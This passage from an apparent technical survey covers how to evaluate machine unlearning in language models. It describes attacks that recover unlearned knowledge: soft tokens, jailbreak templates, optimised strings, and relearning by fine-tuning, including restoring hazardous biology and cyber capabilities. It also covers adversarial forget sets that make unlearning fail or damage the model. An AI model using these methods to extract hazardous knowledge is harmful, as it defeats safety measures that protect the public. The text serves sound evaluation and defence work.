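A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. Someone with the weights can choose these vectors directly, and vectors chosen this way, which need not correspond to any word, are called soft tokens. The tester appends a few soft tokens to a question and adjusts them until the model produces the forgotten answer. If this takes more soft tokens after unlearning than before, the unlearning has presumably made the knowledge harder to reach.

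Chen and colleagues ran the test on TOFU with seven unlearning methods. With Llama 2, the unlearned models needed between 3.06 and 3.40 soft tokens on average, and the model before unlearning needed 2.95. A model never trained on TOFU, which could not have memorized its invented authors, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for Llama 3 were similar.

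They then used soft tokens to make models output random strings of characters, which no training set would contain. One soft token was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

This is less surprising given how much information a soft token can hold. Each character came from a set of 94, so 150 of them contain $150\log_2 94\approx983$ bits. A soft token for these models is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. The tester therefore has ample room to encode the answer in the prompt and have the model output it.

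Strings of ordinary tokens have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can hold about 340 bits, enough to spell out a short answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that such attacks may suit auditing better because they are weaker, but leave the question open. The safest design is to optimise the string on one set of questions and test it on another, because a string can't contain answers that the search never used. Yuan and colleagues did this in some of their experiments.

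The soft-token attack requires knowing the answer in advance, so it is also unclear who would use it to extract a secret. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that a partial answer might be enough to extract the rest.

### Subtracting the never-trained model

The remedy follows from the failure. Run the same attack on a model that never saw the data, and count only the difference. If $a$ is the attack's success rate on each model, the share of recoverable knowledge that survives unlearning is

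$$R=\frac{a_{\text{unlearned}}-a_{\text{never}}}{a_{\text{before}}-a_{\text{never}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the attack gets no more from the unlearned model than from one that never learned the facts, and 1 means unlearning made no difference. For soft tokens the denominator is about zero, so the attack can't measure unlearning, and the tester can find this out before unlearning anything.

The control could change the interpretation of Gupta and colleagues' results. They report 72.8% for NPO and 87.5% before unlearning, but no rate for a never-trained model. If that rate were 10%, $R$ would be 81% and NPO would have failed badly. If it were 60%, $R$ would be 47%, and if it were 72.8%, NPO would have succeeded completely.

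A model never trained on the two authors might well pass the judge's threshold on many questions. One of the paper's examples of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) retrained the same base model without the two authors and found that the model's answers still scored 0.409 for wording shared with the correct ones. This overlap matters because the judge's scores follow shared wording closely and its threshold is only 0.2.

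An attack that searches has to be rerun from scratch on the control, the model never trained on the forgotten data, using the same procedure and the same amount of computation. A prompt optimised for the unlearned model would probably work less well on the control regardless of what either model knows, and the difference would look like surviving knowledge.

This control is available for TOFU and MUSE, but for WMDP it would require repeating the pretraining on filtered data.

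### Further training, by accident or on purpose

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that no simple prompt can retrieve. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, call this relearning. An attacker needs either the weights or access to a service that fine-tunes the model for customers.

A model trained on the forgotten facts will reproduce them even if the unlearning was perfect, so this training can't show whether the model had retained them. Hu and colleagues therefore chose text that doesn't contain the answers. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they used general paragraphs based on public articles. For Harry Potter, they used general facts about the characters, written by GPT-4, and then prompted the model to continue passages from one of the novels word for word.

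The table shows a judge's scores, from 1 to 10, for answers to hazardous questions, and a Harry Potter score, from 0 to 1, that measures overlap with the real text. The original models scored 5.92 on the hazardous questions and 0.84 on Harry Potter.

| Method | Hazardous, after unlearning | Hazardous, after relearning | Harry Potter, after unlearning | Harry Potter, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
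| GA | 1.27 | 6.20 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| GA + KL | 2.19 | 6.14 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 | 5.87 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

The Harry Potter result is more convincing, although it is based on only 15 passages. A model can't learn the exact sentences of a novel from general facts about Ron Weasley, so the sentences must still have been in the weights. The model that never trained on the novels scored only about 0.14 on a similar test.

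The hazardous-knowledge scores are harder to interpret. Three of them end up above the original model's, which suggests that the judge's scores depend on something besides knowledge. Unlearning by gradient ascent can leave a model writing broken text, and further training on almost any clean prose might restore its fluency and therefore its score. Giving the same further training to a model never trained on the hazardous material would separate restored fluency from recovered knowledge, but no such model exists for this benchmark.

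A small experiment in the same paper shows that the choice of retraining text matters. The researchers trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" often appeared as a pair, then made it unlearn the lists. Retraining it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought back "Mark" in every test when the pair had occurred seven times in each list, but never when it had occurred once. Lists of women's names restored the pair in only 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

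On that evidence, routine fine-tuning on unrelated data should be fairly safe, and only someone who picks related text would recover much of what was unlearned. RMU seems to be an exception. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model unlearned with RMU. When Hu and colleagues tested RMU, relearning easily restored the model's answers to multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences, and it worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

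We can't tell from the text alone which of these are accidents and which are attacks. A company building a chatbot for Harry Potter fans might fine-tune on the same character facts that Hu and colleagues used, with no wish to recover the novels. That would be a natural perturbation, even if it happened to recover them. Training on the forget set itself to recover its contents is clearly an attack.

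The ten unrelated examples are the most troubling case for an operator because the recovery doesn't depend on finding the right text. Łucki and colleagues present the result as an attack, but an ordinary customer could cause the same recovery without knowing the model had unlearned anything. However, a tester also chooses the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and picking whichever settings recover the most is itself a search. A test of accidental recovery should therefore fix these settings in advance at values customers normally use.

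More unlearning can make relearning harder. On TOFU, after light unlearning by gradient ascent, Hu and colleagues recovered book titles that were missing from the text used for relearning more than 70% of the time. They recovered them less often after more unlearning steps, but extra steps also risk destroying the model's other abilities.

### Where a recent method stands

BLADE, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to forget thoroughly without that damage. Its forget loss makes the model uncertain about each token of the forgotten text, and stops once the model is uncertain enough:

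$$\ell_f=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big).$$

$H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. Its maximum for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens is $\log V$. With $\tau=0.7$, a token stops contributing when its entropy reaches 70% of that maximum. Before every forgetting step, the method also trains on retain data to repair earlier damage.

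The table shows how often jailbreaks and optimised strings succeeded in attacking a one-billion-parameter model that had unlearned the smallest TOFU split. The jailbreaks are two fixed templates wrapped around each question. The optimised strings are 20 tokens long, and the researchers tested them on only 25 questions.

| Method | Jailbreak templates (%) | Optimised strings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 2.5 | 0 |
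| NPO | 22.5 | 20 |
| RMU | 26.3 | 16 |
| SimNPO | 50.0 | 28 |

BLADE clearly resists these prompts better than the older methods do, but the never-trained control complicates the comparison. An attack counts as a success when the overlap with the correct answer reaches about 0.5. Without any attack, overlap averaged 0.414 for the retrained model and only 0.038 for BLADE, because BLADE often responds to forgotten questions with gibberish. A fluent wrong guess can reach the threshold by repeating the question's wording, so some of BLADE's lead may come from producing gibberish rather than from forgetting more.

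The gibberish also reveals the deletion, because a model never trained on an author would guess instead. A user who gets nonsense about one author and fluent answers about the others can infer that someone asked for a deletion. BLADE's PrivLeak score on this split is 88.4. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues treat any positive score as free of leakage, but a score this far above zero also reveals the deletion.

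Relearning is BLADE's acknowledged weakness. After one pass of training on the forget set, its combined score for forgetting and utility fell by an average of 69%, against 61% for PDU, the strongest rival method. This test is much cruder than Hu and colleagues' because the training text contains every answer. A model retrained without the forget set would learn from that text too, so the 69% drop reflects both knowledge that BLADE left in the weights and knowledge that the test added. Repeating the test on BLADE and the retrained model, using text that omits the answers, would show how much each kind of knowledge contributes.

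## Running and reporting an evaluation that keeps the two apart

The tests on BLADE all start from a clean forget set. To measure how well a method works with faulty forget data, a tester has to alter that data and rerun the unlearning after each change. Results for ordinary noise and deliberate attacks are comparable only if both tests use the same model, method and original forget sets, and allow changes of the same size.

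### Writing the threat model

The tester begins by writing down who might interfere and how. Five questions cover most of it:

- Who supplies the forget data?
- How much of it could an attacker change, and could they also tamper with the training data beforehand?
- What would they know about the model, the unlearning algorithm and the stored records?
- Do they want the forgetting to fail, or the model to lose utility?
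- Which score would reveal that outcome?

The answers depend mainly on where the data comes from.

| | In-house corpus | Scraped text | Open deletion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the forget data | The operator's staff, from stored records | Many strangers, few of whom know about the unlearning | The person making the request |
| What an attacker can change | Nothing, without inside help | Their own pages, before the operator collects them | Everything in their own request |
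| Main worry | Gaps and irrelevant facts | Noise, and planted text that makes forgetting fail | Noise, and lost utility for other users |
| Tests needed | Natural noise | Natural noise, plus a search limited to the share of pages an outsider could own | Natural noise, plus a search adapted to the operator's defences |

A natural-noise test is enough if nobody who would gain from a bad result can influence the forget data. An in-house corpus usually meets this condition, but it can still be a poor match for what the model learned, as Kim and colleagues found. The noise should therefore include missing words, missing facts, and facts the model never learned.

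Unlike an in-house corpus, scraped text can include material planted by outsiders, even though the operator's staff collect it. The cybersecurity forget set in WMDP, for example, is a filtered crawl of GitHub, where anyone can publish code. Someone who wanted models to keep their knowledge of a hacking technique could publish misleading material about it and hope that the crawl picks it up. This attack would be slow and uncertain, but a test with random noise can't rule it out. By contrast, people who ask a company to delete their own data have little reason to make the deletion fail, so lost utility is the bigger worry when anyone can request deletion.

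Outsiders may know enough about a model to do serious harm. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that the architecture of every major open-source model family is public. Some attackers need even less information. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the attacker writes the forget data by hand, has no control over the algorithm and never consults the weights. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* also describes an attack that needs no prior access to the training data or the model's internals.

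Whether a test can detect the damage depends on how it is scored. Huang and colleagues ran a targeted version of their image attack, which sharply lowered accuracy on one chosen class of CIFAR-10 images while the other classes lost less than 10 points. If the other nine classes were unharmed, even total failure on one would lower overall accuracy by at most 10 points. A tester should therefore score each class separately. The equivalent for text is to ask ordinary questions that contain the forget set's most frequent words, because a model that has unlearned Ren and colleagues' altered data can do well on all other questions.

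### Matching the budgets

To separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size, the tester measures how far ordinary noise moves the data and limits the attack to that distance. If the attacker can change half of every image while the noise barely alters the pixels, the attack will do more damage whatever its direction.

This is straightforward for images. The tester saves copies in the way that users would. According to Huang and colleagues, common JPEG quality settings lie between 70 and 80, and one widely used tool defaults to 75. For each image, the tester then computes the length of the difference between the copy and the original, and takes a high value, such as the 95th percentile, as the limit $\varepsilon$. After every step of the search, the tester shrinks any change $\delta_j$ to image $j$ that exceeds the limit:

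$$\delta_j\leftarrow\delta_j\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta_j\rVert}\right).$$

The limit has to apply to each image separately. Suppose JPEG compression typically changes a color value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change to one CIFAR-10 image then has a length of $0.02\sqrt{3072}\approx1.1$, and the changes to 20 images have a combined length of about 5. If the tester limits only the combined length, the attacker can put the entire change into one image and alter it about 4.5 times as much as compression would.

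A real attacker doesn't have to stay within a budget based on JPEG noise. The attacker is limited only by the distance beyond which the operator rejects copies, and has no limit if the operator checks nothing. The tester therefore needs a second search at the operator's actual limit to estimate how much harm to expect in practice. The search at the matched budget measures how much harm comes from choosing the direction.

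There is no agreed way to measure the size of a perturbation to text. The obvious candidates are the share of words changed and the similarity of meaning, but they can rank the same edits in opposite orders. For example, TOFU contains the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Rewriting it as "Most of Carmen Montenegro's books are historical novels" changes most of the words but keeps the meaning. Replacing "Historical" with "Science" changes one word in ten and makes the sentence false. A 10% limit on changed words would therefore allow the false sentence but not the paraphrase, and a limit on how much the meaning changes would do the reverse.

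Ren and colleagues' attack would stay within both limits. They put a third of the TOFU questions into one of four templates, such as "Please tell me" followed by the original question. In a request of 400 questions, this adds "please" to about 130 of them. Each question changes only slightly and still asks for the same fact, but the repeated word sets the request apart.

A tester could catch this with a third measure, the largest increase in any one word's share of the whole request. Ordinary paraphrasing also makes some words more common, so the tester can measure that increase and limit the attacker to the same amount. Until someone shows that one measure predicts harm to unlearning, limiting and reporting all three would be safest.

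*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* matches budgets more simply, by comparing 20 optimised tokens with 20 random ones. But no honest user would append random tokens to a document, so this control doesn't show what ordinary noise does.

### Climbing the ladder

The tests are ordered by how much power they give the attacker, from least to most. The amount of compute they take depends mainly on how many times the tester has to run the unlearning algorithm.

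| Test | What it adds | Unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | A baseline for the other tests | One per random seed |
| Random noise | The average harm | Dozens to hundreds |
| Worst of $N$ draws | The harm from unusually bad noise | None beyond the noise test |
| Black-box search | Directed changes, without using gradients | At least 2,000 for 1,000 rounds |
| White-box search | Directed changes that follow the gradient | About 1,000 for 1,000 rounds, each with extra computation |
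| Search adapted to a defence | The harm from an attacker who knows the defence | A new search for each defence |

The noise test already produces the worst result of the $N$ draws, so there is no reason to leave it out. It belongs with the average over those draws because it is still a result about noise.

Suppose that none of 300 noisy forget sets breaks the model. If noise broke it 1% of the time, the probability of seeing no failures would be

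$$(1-0.01)^{300}\approx0.049.$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after $n$ draws without a failure is about $3/n$. This limit does not bound the maximum harm, because an attacker may still find a rare forget set that the draws missed.

The 300 draws also have to be independent. A tester might make 60 noisy copies of each of five forget sets, but if the result depends mostly on the original set, the effective sample size is closer to five. With no failures in five draws, the tester can only conclude that the failure rate is below 45%. This could matter because the damage in Huang and colleagues' ImageNet attacks varied greatly with the starting images. It is better to draw a new forget set each time, or at least to report how many different sets the tester used.

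Running the whole ladder is practical for a small image classifier. Even the black-box search took Huang and colleagues only about nine minutes of GPU time on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the slowest searches averaged 37 minutes. The full study took much longer because Huang and colleagues repeated the searches with many settings, some with up to 5,000 rounds.

Language models are harder to test because each unlearning run takes longer. In the noise experiments by Wang and colleagues, RMU processed 800 passages in batches of four, for a total of 200 steps. If such a run takes five minutes, testing 300 noisy forget sets takes about a day, and a black-box search with 2,000 runs takes a week. Their NPO runs on WMDP had 2,000 steps each, so the same tests would probably take at least ten times as long.

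An exact white-box search would have to follow the gradient back through all those updates, which is hardly practical for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities* avoids this with a method called gradient matching. Let $J(\theta)$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the probability of certain wrong answers, and let $a$ be the string to append to each forget record $x$. The search looks for the string that maximises

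$$\frac{\langle\nabla_\theta J(\theta),\,G(a)\rangle}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert\;\lVert G(a)\rVert},\qquad G(a)=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x\oplus a),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction $G(a)$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one that raises $J$ fastest, so a high value means that the unlearning step also does what the attacker wants. Every gradient comes from the original weights. The search therefore requires no unlearning runs, and the tester needs only one at the end to measure the result.

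The method should work for NPO with little change. Before the first update, NPO's forget gradient is identical to that of gradient ascent, so the search would choose the same string for both. For RMU, the tester would replace $\ell$ with the negative of RMU's forget loss. However, the original weights are a good guide only to the first few updates, so the search may choose a string that has no effect after 200 updates and miss one that has a large effect.

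The last rung matters whenever the operator has a defence. Huang and colleagues' distance checks worked fairly well, but most of the checks failed when the attacker kept the changes small. Ren and colleagues tested their scope-aware defence only against the original templates. An attacker who knew about that defence would include its extra loss term when simulating unlearning, and would try other words and positions in the sentence. Some defences give the attacker no gradient to follow. For instance, if the operator uses the request only to look up stored originals, the attacker has to search over which genuine records to name.

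### Reporting the results

A results table needs separate columns for average forgetting, worst forgetting found, average utility and worst utility found. "Worst found" is more accurate than "worst case" because no practical search is guaranteed to find the true worst case.

The worst results for forgetting and utility will usually come from different forget sets. An attacker who wants to ruin the model has no reason to protect the knowledge in the forget set, so the model may also forget that knowledge very thoroughly after the most damaging request. The tester should therefore report both scores for every forget set that a search finds. Otherwise a reader could think that one request caused both failures.

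Each row should also list the search effort, including the attacker's access, the number of rounds, the settings tried and the total number of unlearning runs. Huang and colleagues kept the most damaging result across their settings, which is the right way to estimate a maximum. But a search with 50 settings has 50 chances to find a bad outcome, so a fair comparison would use the worst of at least 50 random draws rather than their average.

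A failed search is weak evidence that a method is robust, because a stronger search may succeed. Huang and colleagues' white-box search on ImageNet, for example, missed harmful forget sets that their black-box search found. A search that has stopped improving doesn't prove robustness either, since it may have stopped at a poor solution.

The tester can make a failed search more informative by first running the same search on a method with a known weakness. For example, a search over added words should rediscover something like the "please" attack when applied to NPO on TOFU. If it doesn't, its failure to find a weakness in a new method is little evidence that the method is robust.

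*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (July 2026) already reports part of this for questions. It gives the worst forgetting score over all versions of its forget questions, first without and then with translations, role-play and other jailbreaks. The two scores differed by at most two percentage points. It reports retained knowledge and general utility separately. The paper also counts gibberish answers, which separates two methods that might otherwise look similar. When unlearning requests arrived one after another, the paper's own method left 3% of the forgotten knowledge in the worst case and produced no gibberish. The next best method at forgetting left up to 14% and answered more than 70% of the forget questions with gibberish. However, the worst-case scores are maxima over a fixed list of questions, and the experiments don't include altered forget sets.

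### Filling in the table

The table below applies this format to published results. The figures for WMDP and MUSE-Books come from Wang and colleagues, those for NPO on TOFU from Ren and colleagues, and those for CIFAR-10 from Huang and colleagues. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities* provides the film-review results and those for RMU on TOFU. Values for unaltered requests are in brackets, and a dash means the study reports no such result.

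| Method and task | Forgetting, noise | Forgetting, worst found | Utility, noise | Utility, worst found | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, WMDP biology | Accuracy 31.3–33.8% (32.3%) | – | MMLU 56.3–56.9% (56.9%) | – | None |
| NPO, WMDP biology | Accuracy 26.4–32.7% (26.0%) | – | MMLU 45.0–46.8% (44.4%) | – | None |
| NPO, MUSE-Books | PrivLeak −53.5 to −48.7 (−42.1) | – | 50.7–56.9 (57.2) | – | None |
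| NPO, TOFU, LLaMA | – | Score 0.225 (0.199) | – | 0.217 on questions with the word (0.732) | One set of handwritten templates |
| GA, CIFAR-10, 20 images | – | – | – | Retain accuracy down 95.1 points | White-box, many settings |
| GA, film reviews | – | – | – | Three times the success rate of a random string | White-box, 20 added tokens |
| RMU, TOFU, Mistral | – | – | 38% of target ability lost, random records | Nearly all lost, chosen records | White-box, genuine records only |

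No row has all four results. Even Wang and colleagues' noise figures come from one draw of each of several kinds of noise, not from averages over many draws of one kind.

Each row supports a useful claim, but it is easy to claim too much.

| Result | Strongest claim it permits | Common overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, WMDP biology | Four mild kinds of noise changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, in single runs | RMU is robust to corrupted forget data |
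| NPO, WMDP biology | Watermarks weakened forgetting by between 0.4 and 6.6 points | Watermarks don't affect unlearning |
| NPO, MUSE-Books | Verbatim recall stayed near zero, but privacy leakage was worse with all four kinds of noise | Noise leaves forgetting intact |
| NPO, TOFU, LLaMA | A small handwritten change can make a model fail on questions with a common word | A utility of 0.217 is the worst an attacker can cause |
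| GA, CIFAR-10, 20 images | An attacker with the weights can ruin a model that unlearns in one step | All approximate unlearning collapses under attack |
| GA, film reviews | At equal length, the choice of added tokens matters | Attacks on text do three times the harm of natural noise |
| RMU, TOFU, Mistral | Choosing which genuine records to delete can destroy the answers to chosen questions | RMU fails when an attacker alters the text |

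The most important blanks are in the WMDP and MUSE-Books rows. RMU and NPO did well with noisy text on these tasks, but nobody appears to have published a worst-case search over altered text for either method there.

*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, from April 2026, comes closest to filling the blanks, but its only results for altered text use gradient ascent, and it doesn't test NPO, WMDP or MUSE-Books. The November 2026 attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* doesn't alter the text, so the blanks remain.

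The missing adversarial test of RMU on WMDP needn't take much compute. The tester would use gradient matching on the original weights to estimate which 30% of the tokens to mask so that RMU's update does the least harm to the model's biology answers. The tester would then run RMU with the chosen masks and with random masks of the same size. A large difference between the results would refute the broad claim of robustness, while a small one would show only that this search had failed.

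### Is worst-case testing realistic?

One can reasonably object that worst-case tests often assume access that no outsider has, as even Huang and colleagues' black-box search does, and that they take a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues themselves consider the current risk low, because operators have not yet deployed unlearning widely.

Deletion requests come from strangers, and privacy law can require the operator to act on them. *From Anchors to Supervision* calls requests with user-supplied forget sets a security-critical interface and notes that they are hard to vet. Attackers can also use a substitute model to build their requests. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, an attack prepared on one reasoning model and a different dataset still worked on other models. The paper highlights transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94, but these are relative to the highest success rate, so the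 actual rates may be much lower.

The dispute is older than most work on language models. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) objected to the usual test, which deletes randomly drawn records and checks whether the result resembles a retrained model. Random records may have no distinctive effect on a model, so the tester doesn't know what to look for. The paper also proves that two networks can have almost the same weights, and test errors within one percentage point of each other, while their error rates on attacked inputs are 98 points apart. The proof uses linear networks and a specially constructed data distribution, so it doesn't show that such pairs are common.

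Goel and colleagues' alternative, the interclass confusion test, gives the forget set an effect that the tester can measure. The tester swaps the labels of images from two classes, trains a model on the altered dataset and then has the unlearning algorithm remove the mislabelled images. If the model still confuses the two classes more than a model retrained without those images does, some of their influence remains. Confusion on the mislabelled images indicates memorisation, while confusion on new images shows that the model has generalised from the wrong labels. As a control, Goel and colleagues also give random wrong labels to randomly chosen images.

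The objection about access doesn't apply here, because the test doesn't assume that an outsider could swap the labels. The tester swaps them to make incomplete forgetting visible. But the test doesn't cover faulty requests, since the forget set contains exactly the records the model trained on. It also requires training a model from scratch, so it can't be used to test the original training of a large language model.

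One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim of robustness, and it can take little compute. *Position* (2024), a critique of language-model unlearning benchmarks, argues that the benchmarks share features that can overstate progress. According to Ren and colleagues, it found that models fail on a question about retained knowledge when the same prompt includes a question about knowledge they were meant to forget. This test needs no search for an attack. Evaluators have to run compute-intensive searches only if they want to claim worst-case robustness.

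Recent surveys favour stronger tests. Barez and colleagues find simple metrics useful for tracking progress but unsuitable where safety depends on the unlearning, and warn that a narrow set of measures can miss other failures. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, from July 2026, argues that most published evaluations understate the threat by assuming the attacker can only query the model. But it doesn't recommend the strongest test for everything. It considers suppressing the output sufficient if the concern is that users might extract copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge it requires true forgetting, which none of the methods it reviews achieves. Its table of five threats omits hostile deletion requests, so it gives an operator no guidance on testing for them.

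The objections to worst-case testing are persuasive when an operator's staff compile the forget set from stored records, and a good noise test is then the better use of computing time. The objections are much weaker when an operator accepts forget data from the public. If the weights are secret, that operator can reasonably skip searches that need them, but should still try handwritten attacks and attacks prepared on a substitute model, because a stranger could carry out both.
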